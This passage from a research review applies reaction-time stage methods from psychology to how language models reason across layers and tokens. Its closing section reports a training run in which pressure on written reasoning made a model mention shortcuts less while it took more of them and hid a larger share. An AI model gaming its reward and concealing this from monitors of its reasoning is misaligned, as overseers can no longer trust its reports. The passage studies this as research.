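This experiment is close to a factorial design, because two-token and three-token answers both have a first and a second token. An additivity test could check whether the second token settles the same number of layers earlier than the first in both cases. Gupta and colleagues didn't run this test, and its result would be hard to interpret, because the longer answers belonged to different facts from the shorter ones and the analysis included only answers each model got right.

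Chen and colleagues looked for tokens that settled late in the traces of reasoning models. They counted a token as "deep-thinking" if it settled in roughly the last 15 per cent of the layers, which in the 36-layer gpt-oss-120b means layer 31 or later. Words such as "and" settled early, while tokens that followed an operator such as "+" or "=" settled late. In one trace, the answer "13" settled late when it first appeared and earlier when the model repeated it.

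They then asked whether responses with a higher share of such tokens were more often correct. Across eight model settings and four sets of mathematics and science questions, this share had a mean correlation with accuracy of 0.69, compared with −0.59 for the number of tokens. For each correlation, they sorted the responses into five groups and used the group averages. With only five points, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and 12 of the 32 did. But 30 of the 32 were positive, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

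The result depends on the measure of distance between layers. For gpt-oss-120b at medium effort on one set of competition problems, the correlation was 0.87 using the Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.70 using the related Kullback–Leibler divergence. Chen and colleagues suggest that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is unstable when early predictions are spread over many tokens. Even so, an experimenter who finds that a factor increases settling depth should check that the effect also appears with a different measure.

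The share of tokens that settle late also doesn't measure the total amount of work. In one example, 19 per cent of the 3,725 tokens in a correct response settled late, compared with 13.9 per cent of the 27,724 tokens in an incorrect response to the same problem. The incorrect response therefore had a lower share but more late-settling tokens, about 3,850 compared with about 710. gpt-oss-120b also had a lower share at high reasoning effort than at low effort, although it was more accurate. Chen and colleagues suggest that longer traces spread the work over more passes, so that each needs less depth. If so, a factor could both lengthen the trace and reduce the average settling depth, and a test of either measure alone would miss the other effect.

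### Finding the country, then its capital

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found early evidence of separate operations within a single pass in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They gave GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, one example of a country and its capital, then asked for the capital of Poland. The logit lens showed "Poland" as the top prediction at layer 18. The feedforward network in layer 19 changed it to "Warsaw", and the remaining layers did not change it again. They call these phases argument formation, function application and saturation. They found the same order, at similar relative depths, in models with up to 176 billion weights.

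To test the second phase, they took the vector that layer 19 had added for Poland and inserted it into a forward pass over meaningless text, "table mug free China", repeated several times. The top prediction became "Beijing". Across all the countries, the insertion raised the correct capital from about tenth place to third on average, and to first place in 21 per cent of cases. A similar vector for capitalising words succeeded in 54 per cent of cases.

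This is good evidence that the operation "find the capital" is separate from the country it applies to, but weaker evidence that the operation happens in one layer. Merullo and colleagues had to replace the feedforward output of layers 18 to 23 for the insertion to work well, and they think the model probably applies the operation over several layers. The mechanism appeared only for one-to-one relations, such as countries and capitals.

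They didn't vary the difficulty of the two phases. An additive-factors experiment could cross well-known and obscure countries with well-known and obscure relations, such as a capital and a national flower. However, the fixed order of the layers creates a problem that Sternberg's method doesn't have with people. If a person takes longer to identify the country, the search for its capital starts later and takes just as long. But suppose a model stores capitals in layer 19. Identifying the country at layer 12 instead of 16 wouldn't produce the answer sooner, and identifying it at layer 21 would be too late. A delay in the first operation could then have no effect on the layer at which the answer settles, or it could cause an error.

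### When the second step comes too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of failure with questions that require two facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to find John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. The researchers read the vectors with Patchscopes, which inserts a vector into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what the vector represents. If the model writes "John Lennon", the vector contained that information.

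When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the intermediate person or thing (John Lennon in the example) first appeared at layer 8.9 on average, at the end of the word "Imagine" or its equivalent. The final answer first appeared at layer 13.5, at the last token of the question. The other five models showed the same order. However, Patchscopes found the intermediate person or thing in only 46 per cent of correct cases for Llama 3 8B, and in 49 to 75 per cent for the other models.

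Biran and colleagues also studied questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each half separately. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate result appeared at layer 11.9 for these questions, three layers later than for questions the model got right. They proposed that the remaining layers didn't contain the fact needed for the second step. But the delay was much smaller in some models, and in two of the six, the intermediate result appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

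A second experiment further supports the explanation. The researchers copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one and continued the pass from there, so that the model could use the earlier layers again. This corrected 32 to 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and the token. They counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has about 500 pairs, so some of the corrections could be due to chance. Still, many of the failures evidently didn't come from missing knowledge.

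The experiment also shows that how late a result seems to appear can depend heavily on the method used to detect it. Patchscopes found the intermediate result in early layers where it was not among the logit lens's top tokens. A researcher using only the logit lens would have placed the first step in a much later layer, and might have concluded that the two steps happen almost together.

Biran and colleagues grouped cases by outcome, success or failure, rather than by an experimental factor. A factorial version would vary whether each fact is common or rare and measure accuracy and depth. If a rare first fact delays the intermediate result by three layers, the final answer might appear three layers later, at the usual layer or not at all. Answers that never appear have no depth to average, so analysing only correct answers could understate the effect of the first fact.

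### Collecting the options and choosing between them

In multiple-choice questions, the two operations are listing the permitted answers and picking one. Gupta and colleagues found that the letters A, B, C and D reached the top ranks within roughly the first half of the layers. The model's top prediction then switched among them before settling.

They checked this order by moving a vector from a pass that was judging whether a text was positive or negative into a pass that was answering a multiple-choice question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a later one. The change happened at about the layer where the tuned lens had shown the options reaching the top ranks, so the two methods agree.

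This is among the clearest evidence for an order of operations within a pass. It would also suit an additive-factors design, since the number of options should affect the first operation and the similarity between the two best options should affect the second. Gupta and colleagues compared different tasks but didn't cross these factors.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from models and swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy. Deleting the first layer severely damaged performance, but deleting or swapping middle layers did little harm, and swapping did less than deleting.

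From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages:

| Proposed stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Detokenization | The first layers combine tokens into words and names |
| Feature engineering | The model builds up information about meaning and context |
| Prediction ensembling | Many components together raise the probability of plausible next tokens |
| Residual sharpening | The last layers remove information that is no longer useful and adjust the final probabilities |

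Part of the evidence for the first stage is that attention in the early layers concentrates on nearby tokens. Part of the evidence for the third is that individual feedforward units that raise the probability of particular tokens become common after the midpoint. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries are fuzzy, that more than one stage can be active at once and that their results are averages over many tokens. Their stages are regions of the stack where one kind of work predominates. They are not stages in Sternberg's sense, because if two neighbouring layers can be swapped with little harm, neither can depend heavily on the other having finished.

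Deleting a layer raises the question of whether the remaining layers still do the same thing, just as Donders's subtraction raises the question of whether adding an operation changes the others. Lad and colleagues suspect that models contain many partly redundant paths, so other layers can make up for a missing one. A small loss of accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the deleted layer did little. Because they removed one layer at a time, they couldn't tell whether deleting two layers together does as much damage as the two separate deletions combined.

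Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped layers in Llama 3.1 70B and measured the effects on later layers and later tokens separately. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier one, but it hardly changed what the following layers added and had almost no effect on later tokens. The second half seems to refine the current prediction, while the first half produces results that the rest of the computation uses. So a prediction that settles in a late layer may need more refinement without needing another step of reasoning.

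### Harder problems, deeper processing?

If depth worked like reaction time, harder problems should use more of it. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

d = Σ l × e(l) / Σ e(l)

Here e(l) is the effect that skipping layer l has on later tokens. If layers 10, 20 and 30 had effects of 3, 2 and 1, the score would be (30 + 40 + 30)/6 = 16.7. Neither the difficulty of a mathematics problem nor the number of facts a question required made any visible difference to the score.

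There were only 20 examples at each level, so a small shift could have gone unnoticed. The mathematics result may also reflect the fact that a harder problem can take more steps without any single step being harder. The extra difficulty could then lengthen the text without requiring more layers in any single pass. This explanation works less well for the questions with several facts, and their results conflict with a simple picture in which each additional fact uses another group of layers.

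Csordás and colleagues varied difficulty and the number of facts in separate sets of questions. Crossing the two factors in one set would not have helped to identify stages if neither affects depth. Their effects would be additive only because both were zero, which is not evidence for two stages.

In a model with a fixed number of layers, difficulty may show up as errors instead. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, studied sums such as 147 + 255 = 402. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write one digit per token, starting with the hundreds. Here the tens digits, 4 and 5, add to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on whether the units produce a carry.

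The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each digit of the answer from the vector at every layer. When Mistral and Gemma were about to write the first digit, the probes could identify the last one less than 24 per cent of the time at any layer. Both models also got the first digit wrong much more often when the tens added up to 9. They apparently look one digit ahead and otherwise guess. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so guessing the carry in those cases would give about 95 per cent accuracy on the first digit. The models scored between 94.6 and 98.0 per cent. (Baeumel and colleagues predict 97.4 per cent, but their calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally common.)

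Llama-3-8B writes a three-digit number as a single token, and the probes could read all three digits during that one pass. The work done in a single pass for the same sum therefore depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens. Comparing settling depths across models that split numbers differently would repeat Donders's mistake of assuming that two tasks share their other operations. Baeumel and colleagues compared accuracy across five kinds of carry but did not compare settling depths.

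### Tempting answers in people and models

A wrong answer that comes easily to mind slows people down. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) tested whether such an answer also delays a language model's decision, measured in layers. They defined "time to decision" as the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead of the wrong one through the final layer. They tested 18 models with between 124 million and 405 billion weights.

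The correct answer generally began to rank above the wrong one at a later layer when the wrong one was tempting (Chicago as the capital of Illinois) than when it was not (Marseille as the capital of France). In OLMo-2 13B, the tempting answers ranked higher in the middle layers, and the correct ones moved above them in later layers. The tempting answers ranked higher throughout GPT-2, but not at any stage in Llama-3.1 405B, the largest model.

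The delay was smaller in larger models. This interaction between question type and model size isn't evidence about processing stages, because it compares different models, much like finding that a distraction slows children more than adults. The scoring may also have contributed to the interaction. If the correct answer never took the lead, Hu, Lepori and Franke recorded the last layer as the time to decision. Errors therefore counted as the slowest possible decisions, and small models presumably make more errors on questions with a tempting wrong answer.

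Their syllogisms come closer to crossing two factors, validity and believability, within a model. A tempting answer arises when logic conflicts with belief, as when a valid argument has an unbelievable conclusion or an invalid one has a believable conclusion. If these conflicts delay the decision, validity and believability interact. But the researchers compared 48 conflicting arguments with 144 others, whereas the groups would be equal in a simple two-by-two design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the interaction.

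The second part of the study compared processing across layers with human behaviour. People typed the names of capitals, chose between two cities, classified animals with a computer mouse or judged syllogisms. The human measures included accuracy, response time, backspace use and detours in the mouse's path. Hu, Lepori and Franke first predicted these from the model's final probabilities, then added measures of how the model's prediction changed across layers. They found that this improved many of their predictions of human behaviour, and that results with the tuned lens were similar for the models they could check. Larger models weren't consistently better at predicting human behaviour, and they were worse on the animal task.

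This is stronger evidence than a simple correlation, because the layers contributed information that the final output didn't. It still shows only that the same questions tend to produce long or indirect processing in both people and models. In the questions about capitals, people saw only those with a tempting answer, so the study can't show whether the temptation slowed people as it delayed the models.

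### Models that repeat their layers

Some models, called looped models, run the same layers several times in one pass. A block of four layers that runs six times gives 24 layers of processing with the weights of only four. This could avoid the problem of the second step coming too late. If the block contains the fact that Yoko Ono was married to John Lennon, the model can use that fact in any round after it has found Lennon. Biran and colleagues did something similar by hand when they copied a vector from a late layer back into an early one.

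Csordás and colleagues trained ordinary models and MoEUT, which shares weights between layers, on mathematics problems and compared them. They replaced one token's vector at one layer with an uninformative average and checked whether the answer changed. This test shows how deep in the network the model still uses that token. MoEUT used more of its depth, and the depth it used seemed to vary more with the problem. But the detailed comparison covered only four problems, and it measured where information mattered, not when processing stopped.

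The ordinary models also used deeper layers for later steps when the researchers trained them from scratch on mathematics. Both kinds of model used more of their layers on the answer when they weren't trained to predict the question. So repeated layers are probably not the only way to make depth depend on the problem.

A looped model most resembles a person in a reaction-time experiment when a stopping rule sets the number of rounds for each token. Suppose an easy two-fact question takes four rounds, and making either fact rare adds two. If the model must finish the first search before starting the second, a question with two rare facts should take eight rounds. If it searches for both at once and combines the results, the question might take only six. Unlike an ordinary forward pass, the model could take extra rounds when the first search ran late, as long as the experimenter set the maximum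 well above eight.

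## Interventions on the reasoning: interrupting it, labelling its parts and altering internal states

The total length of a reasoning trace and the layer depth at which a prediction settles each combine several operations in one number. Smulders and colleagues used brain recordings to split a reaction time in two and see which part each factor changed. Experimenters can split a model's reasoning more freely by stopping it at any word, sorting its sentences by function, or changing a sentence and letting the model continue. Researchers have used all three methods, mostly to shorten traces or to find out whether the traces can be trusted. No published study appears to have used these methods to test which factor changes which stage.

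### Forcing an answer partway through

In response-signal experiments, psychologists tell people to answer at different moments and plot accuracy against the time allowed. They often describe the curve with an exponential:

accuracy = chance + (ceiling − chance) × (1 − e^(−r × (t − d)))

Here t is the time allowed, d is when accuracy first rises above chance, and r is how fast accuracy then approaches its ceiling. For a model, t can be the number of reasoning tokens before the interruption. Suppose a question has four options, the ceiling is 95 per cent, d is 40 tokens and r is 0.01 per token. One factor increases d by 50 tokens, and another halves r.

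| Tokens before the interruption | Neither factor (%) | Later start (%) | Slower rise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 48.1 | 25.0 | 37.7 |
| 140 | 69.2 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| 240 | 85.5 | 79.4 | 69.2 |

An experimenter couldn't tell the two factors apart by cutting every trace at 140 tokens, but could by looking at the whole curve. One would expect a later start if the factor prolonged an operation that has to finish before the model has any useful information, such as finding the right expression in a word problem.

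People can answer only once per trial, because answering ends the trial. An experimenter can copy a model's unfinished reasoning trace, force an answer from the copy and continue the original, so a single trace yields a series of answers.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted the reasoning after every sentence. They inserted the marker that normally ends the reasoning, added the opening words of an answer and recorded how the model completed it. They tested three Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, numerical problems, choosing a software tool and writing a search query. With Qwen3-4B, averaged over all the tasks, the forced answer changed in only 32 per cent of cases. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. When it had to choose a tool, its answer almost never changed.

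In the other 68 per cent, the model gave the same answer without a trace as it gave at the end. This is strong evidence that total length often measures something other than the time needed to reach an answer. For multiple-choice questions, though, the figure probably overstates how often this happens. A model that guesses B and then works out that the answer is B shows no change, even if its confidence rises from 30 to 99 per cent. Plotting the probability of the final answer would show that rise.

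On multiple-choice and numerical problems, the models' forced answers also changed briefly and then changed back about three times per trace. Datta and colleagues therefore also analysed a smoothed series, in which a new answer counts only once it has lasted for several sentences. The measured moment of decision depends on such a rule, as settling depth does.

How early the answer is available depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) forced answers from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b at different points in the reasoning trace and checked how often they matched the model's eventual answer. On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly test recall, the match was good from the start of the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it began near chance and improved gradually. This gradual average could mean that the model approached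 each answer gradually, or that it jumped from a guess to its eventual answer at a different point in each trace. The series of answers from each trace can distinguish the two.

Model size also matters, since a question that requires written reasoning from a small model can require almost none from a larger one. Boppana and colleagues trained probes to read the eventual answer from the internal vectors of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On MMLU-Redux, the probe for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion weights, started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning trace. The probe for the full-sized model was accurate almost immediately.

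A forced answer is informative only if the model stops reasoning. *OS-Pruner* (2026), which tests ways to shorten traces, found that some models continue reasoning in the answer section when cut off very early. In one trace, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reviewed how to multiply polynomials and never reached an answer. By contrast, gpt-oss-20b gave only an answer when told to. An experimenter can limit the answer to a few tokens or count any extra reasoning as part of the trace.

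*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) examines models that reason in up to six internal vectors, called latent tokens, instead of written steps. If such a model gives the same answer with fewer latent tokens, the task may be too easy to need them, or the training that taught the model to use them may have improved it in other ways. The paper finds evidence for the second explanation. So comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one could mislead, because the reasoning model's better answers may come from its training rather than its extra tokens.

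### Telling the model how many steps to use

Experimenters can also ask a model for a shorter or longer trace instead of interrupting it. In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) told seven models to use zero, about three, about seven, about fifteen or unlimited reasoning steps, and collected 7,875 responses. Some questions had definite answers, while others involved deep uncertainty, such as forecasts of one-off events and ethical dilemmas. More reasoning lowered accuracy on the uncertain questions by an estimated 17.3 percentage points (95 per cent credible interval 7.7 to 25.5), but did not have this effect on the questions with definite answers. The loss was clear in the capable medium-sized and large models, less certain in the two most advanced systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest.

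Bogdan's main analysis used the randomly assigned number of steps rather than the number the models wrote. This is sensible because a model may write more when a question is hard, which would make long traces look harmful. The size of the accuracy loss is harder to interpret, since accuracy on an ethical dilemma depends on how someone scores the answer.

Telling a model at the outset that it has three steps may change the method it uses, which is a problem for research on stages. This is Külpe's objection again. Interruption avoids the problem because it leaves everything before it unchanged. Models may also fail to follow the instruction. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that DeepSeek-R1 had trouble keeping to token limits stated in the prompt.

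### Labelling the parts of a trace

Labelling the parts of a readable trace lets researchers measure the length of each operation separately. In the most detailed attempt so far, *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) divided traces into paragraphs and sorted these into 17 categories, such as defining the problem, deduction, proposing a hypothesis and checking earlier work. People labelled 9,841 paragraphs of mathematical reasoning, and a language model labelled another 267,693. Most of the traces came from DeepSeek-R1. The 931 traces for problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, averaged 191 paragraphs each.

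Chen, Wu and colleagues found that the model spent a smaller share of its paragraphs recalling and reorganising earlier results in incorrect traces than in correct ones. It also proposed hypotheses later in incorrect traces, on average 47 per cent of the way through, compared with 35 per cent in correct traces. Merging the 17 categories into five hid some of these differences, so the choice of categories can determine what a researcher finds.

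The comparison doesn't test for stages, because correctness is an outcome the experimenters didn't vary. Proposing a hypothesis late might cause a model to fail, but a model might also resort to hypotheses because its earlier attempts failed.

Their measure could also mislead in an experiment on stages. Suppose a model sets up a problem in 40 tokens and calculates the answer in 60, and larger numbers lengthen the calculation to 160. The set-up is still 40 tokens long, but its share of the trace falls from 40 to 20 per cent. Larger numbers would seem to affect both operations when they affect only the calculation. Dividing every trace into 25 equal bins, as the study based on Schoenfeld's categories does, has the same effect, so a test of selective influence needs absolute lengths.

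It also needs accurate labels. The labelling model agreed with the experts fairly well overall, with a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Averaged over categories, kappa was only 0.59, because agreement was poor for the rare ones. Labelling errors can make a factor appear to affect an operation that it doesn't affect. If the model labels a tenth of the calculation as set-up, an extra 100 tokens of calculation will appear as 90 tokens of calculation and 10 of set-up. Experts could estimate the size of this error by labelling a sample of traces from every condition.

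One set of labels will not suit every model. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, DeepSeek-R1 defines the problem, breaks it down to reach a provisional answer and then reconsiders it, often several times, before finishing. Qwen3's traces have a similar structure, but gpt-oss's are very different.

### Finding stages without naming them first

Researchers who study people can find processing stages without deciding in advance what they are. In a 2016 paper named after Sternberg's *The discovery of processing stages*, John Anderson and colleagues applied a hidden semi-Markov model to brain recordings. Such a model assumes that a system passes through a series of hidden states, each of which lasts for a variable time and produces a typical pattern in the data. An algorithm searches for the states and durations that make the recordings most probable.

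The paper describes an earlier brain-imaging study by Anderson and Fincham in which people solved unfamiliar mathematical problems. The analysis found four stages, and the researchers interpreted them as taking in the problem, planning, solving and responding. Planning took longer when the problem required a new method, solving when it required more calculation, and responding when the answer required more keystrokes. The time for taking in the problem stayed the same. A researcher would hope to find much the same pattern in a model's reasoning.

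In the 2016 study, 20 people memorised pairs of words and later had to recognise them. Electrical signals at the scalp can be measured over much shorter intervals than brain imaging allows, so the researchers could look for stages lasting a fraction of a second. They assumed that each new stage begins with a brief peak in the signal, and compared models with different numbers of peaks. To avoid finding patterns in noise, they fitted each model to 19 people and tested how well it predicted the remaining person's signal. A model with five peaks, and therefore six stages, did better than any model with fewer peaks for 17 of the 20 people.

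The researchers next tested which stages the experimental conditions affected. Average response times ranged from 702 milliseconds for pairs of entirely new words to 1,342 for the hardest recombined pairs. A model in which only the fourth and fifth stages varied between conditions made better predictions for all 20 people than one in which no stage varied. Letting every stage vary improved the predictions further for only eight of them. The researchers interpret the fourth stage as retrieving a memory and the fifth as deciding whether it matches.

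They also reanalysed recordings from 18 people doing Sternberg's memory-scanning task with lists of two, four or six letters. Both Sternberg's theory and their own predicted that longer lists would prolong the third of five stages. The data instead fit a longer fourth stage better, but only for 13 of the 18 people, which could be due to chance. Still, this result went against the researchers' own theory, so the method doesn't simply confirm what they expect.

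Some of its conclusions depend on judgement. For the word pairs, a sixth peak improved the predictions for 15 of the 20 people, but the researchers kept five, partly because a simpler theory with five peaks did about as well. A more serious limitation is that the model assumes one state follows another. It can estimate how many stages there are and what changes them, but it would also produce a list of stages if it were fitted to a cascade.

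The same procedure would work on a reasoning trace, with sentences in place of moments in the recording. The experimenter could represent each sentence as a vector, fit models with different numbers of states, keep the one that best predicted new problems, and then let a factor change the duration of one state at a time. Anderson assumed that each state occurs once, in a fixed order, but a reasoning model often goes back to an earlier kind of step. He also assumed that a state looks the same in every condition. If large numbers changed the vectors as well as the length of the calculation, the algorithm might classify calculating with large numbers as a separate state.

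### Why separate lengths are better evidence than an additive total

Once each operation has its own length, the experimenter can ask directly whether each factor changes only one of them. Take the invented word problems that combined clear or confusing wording with small or large numbers, with average lengths of 100, 150, 200 and 250 tokens. The totals are exactly additive. Here are two ways in which the model could have produced them:

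| Condition | Total | Selective influence (set-up + calculation) | Each factor changes both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear wording, small numbers | 100 | 40 + 60 | 40 + 60 |
| Confusing wording, small numbers | 150 | 90 + 60 | 70 + 80 |
| Clear wording, large numbers | 200 | 40 + 160 | 60 + 140 |
| Both difficulties | 250 | 90 + 160 | 90 + 160 |

In the last column, confusing wording adds 30 tokens to the set-up and 20 to the calculation, while large numbers add 20 to the set-up and 80 to the calculation. The separate lengths show that neither factor is selective, but the totals don't.

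Additivity in the total length tests only one prediction, that the interaction is zero, while measuring the two segments separately tests four, because each factor must lengthen its own segment and leave the other unchanged. The separate lengths also serve as pure measures, so the conclusion doesn't depend on a rule for combining them. The choice between token counts and their logarithms matters much less too, because a factor that has no effect on a segment has none on either scale.

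Showing that a segment is unchanged requires an equivalence test like the one for an interaction. A single trace can also contain several rounds of set-up and calculation. In that case, token totals for each category would show that the model can lengthen one kind of work without the other, but not that it finishes one before starting the other.

### Changing a sentence or an internal state

A segment may be well labelled and respond to the right factor, yet contribute nothing to the answer. An experimenter can test this by resampling, which means keeping everything before the segment, replacing the segment and letting the model continue many times. If 90 of 100 continuations reach the right answer with the original segment, a drop to 88 with a different one means the segment made little difference to whether the model succeeded, while a drop to 30 means it mattered.

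Chen, Wu and colleagues did something similar with traces for ten questions. They replaced a step with one that conflicted with it, regenerated the rest of the trace and estimated how necessary the original step had been to success, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.41, and it rose to 0.88 after they pruned the steps that seemed dispensable.

Part of that rise is inevitable, because removing the low scores raises the average. A low score also doesn't always mean that a step was unnecessary. If a model works out the same result twice, replacing either calculation alone leaves the answer unchanged, although the model needs at least one of them. If it corrects a planted error by redoing the step, the original step will look unnecessary even though the model had to do the work again. Comparing the lengths of the continuations as well as their answers would help detect these repairs, since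 they take extra tokens.

Checks written after an answer appear to do very little. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers this way, all formatting mistakes. QwQ, another reasoning model, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Chen, Wu and colleagues then took 62 cases in which one of the models had failed to correct itself, cut the trace after the first wrong answer and prompted the model to explain the error and reconsider its approach. This led to 43 corrections. But they had chosen these cases because the models failed, so the models might have corrected some of them on any second attempt. A fair comparison would give the same models an equally long continuation without the prompt.

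Boppana and colleagues point out that resampling can require too much compute for very large models or long traces. Generating 100 continuations from each step of a 191-step, 10,000-token trace would take about 96 million tokens (191 × 100 × 5,000), since each continuation covers half the trace on average. Resampling only a few segments makes the amount of compute manageable.

Patching changes the model's internal values instead of its words. Researchers have used it to locate operations within a forward pass, and it could also test the connection between two segments of a trace. Suppose the model solves Weng's problem, in which 50 minutes at $12 an hour earns $10, and a second version in which 40 minutes earns $8. The experimenter copies the vectors for the set-up from the second run into the first, without changing the words, and lets the model calculate. If it now writes $8, the calculation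 was using values stored at the set-up rather than just the number 50 in the text. Resampling can't show this, because it changes the words and the vectors together.

### Written steps and computed steps

All these methods use the text to divide up the reasoning, but the model may not carry out each step where the text describes it, as Hu's letter in PNAS suggested. If a model had computed the answer before it began writing, but wrote longer explanations for larger numbers, large numbers would lengthen the calculation segment and leave the set-up unchanged. This would look like perfect selective influence, even though the model did no calculation in the text.

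To measure the gap between a model's written reasoning and its computation, Boppana and colleagues had a second language model read each reasoning trace up to a given point and judge whether it had already indicated an answer. On MMLU-Redux, forced answers were accurate long before the second model could identify an answer in the text. For DeepSeek-R1, the slopes of the two accuracy curves differed by 0.505 on MMLU-Redux but by only 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, the differences were 0.334 and 0.185. On hard questions, at least for DeepSeek-R1, the written reasoning and the computation seem to progress at about the same rate.

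They also looked at moments when a model backtracks or has a sudden realisation. These moments occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probes detected large changes in the model's internal confidence, so they are probably not just a stylistic habit. But they didn't consistently occur at the same point as the changes. A word such as "wait" is therefore some evidence that a model was uncertain during a trace, but it doesn't reliably mark where one stage ended and the next began.

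An experimenter can test whether a model calculates in the segment labelled as calculation by forcing it to answer just before and just after that segment. If the model is already right before the segment, it doesn't do the calculation there. If accuracy rises from chance to its ceiling within the segment, and the rise takes more tokens for larger numbers, the label matches the computation. Smaller models suit this test because Cheng and colleagues found that they calculated far more accurately when they could write a trace.

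Training can also make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. Google analysed a training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning, and looked for signs of shortcuts, which are ways of earning a good score without properly doing the task. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

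If shortcuts increased in proportion to the signs of them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. A researcher who measured only the text about shortcuts would have wrongly concluded that the model was taking fewer of them. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the direct pressure probably caused the drop in mentions.

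This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. It shows what direct pressure can do to a trace, but it doesn't show how often traces mislead. Milder pressure is common, though. DeepSeek-R1's developers, for example, trained it partly on traces that people had corrected and rewarded it for not mixing languages. So even a trace that anyone can read in full partly reflects how the model's developers wanted it to look.
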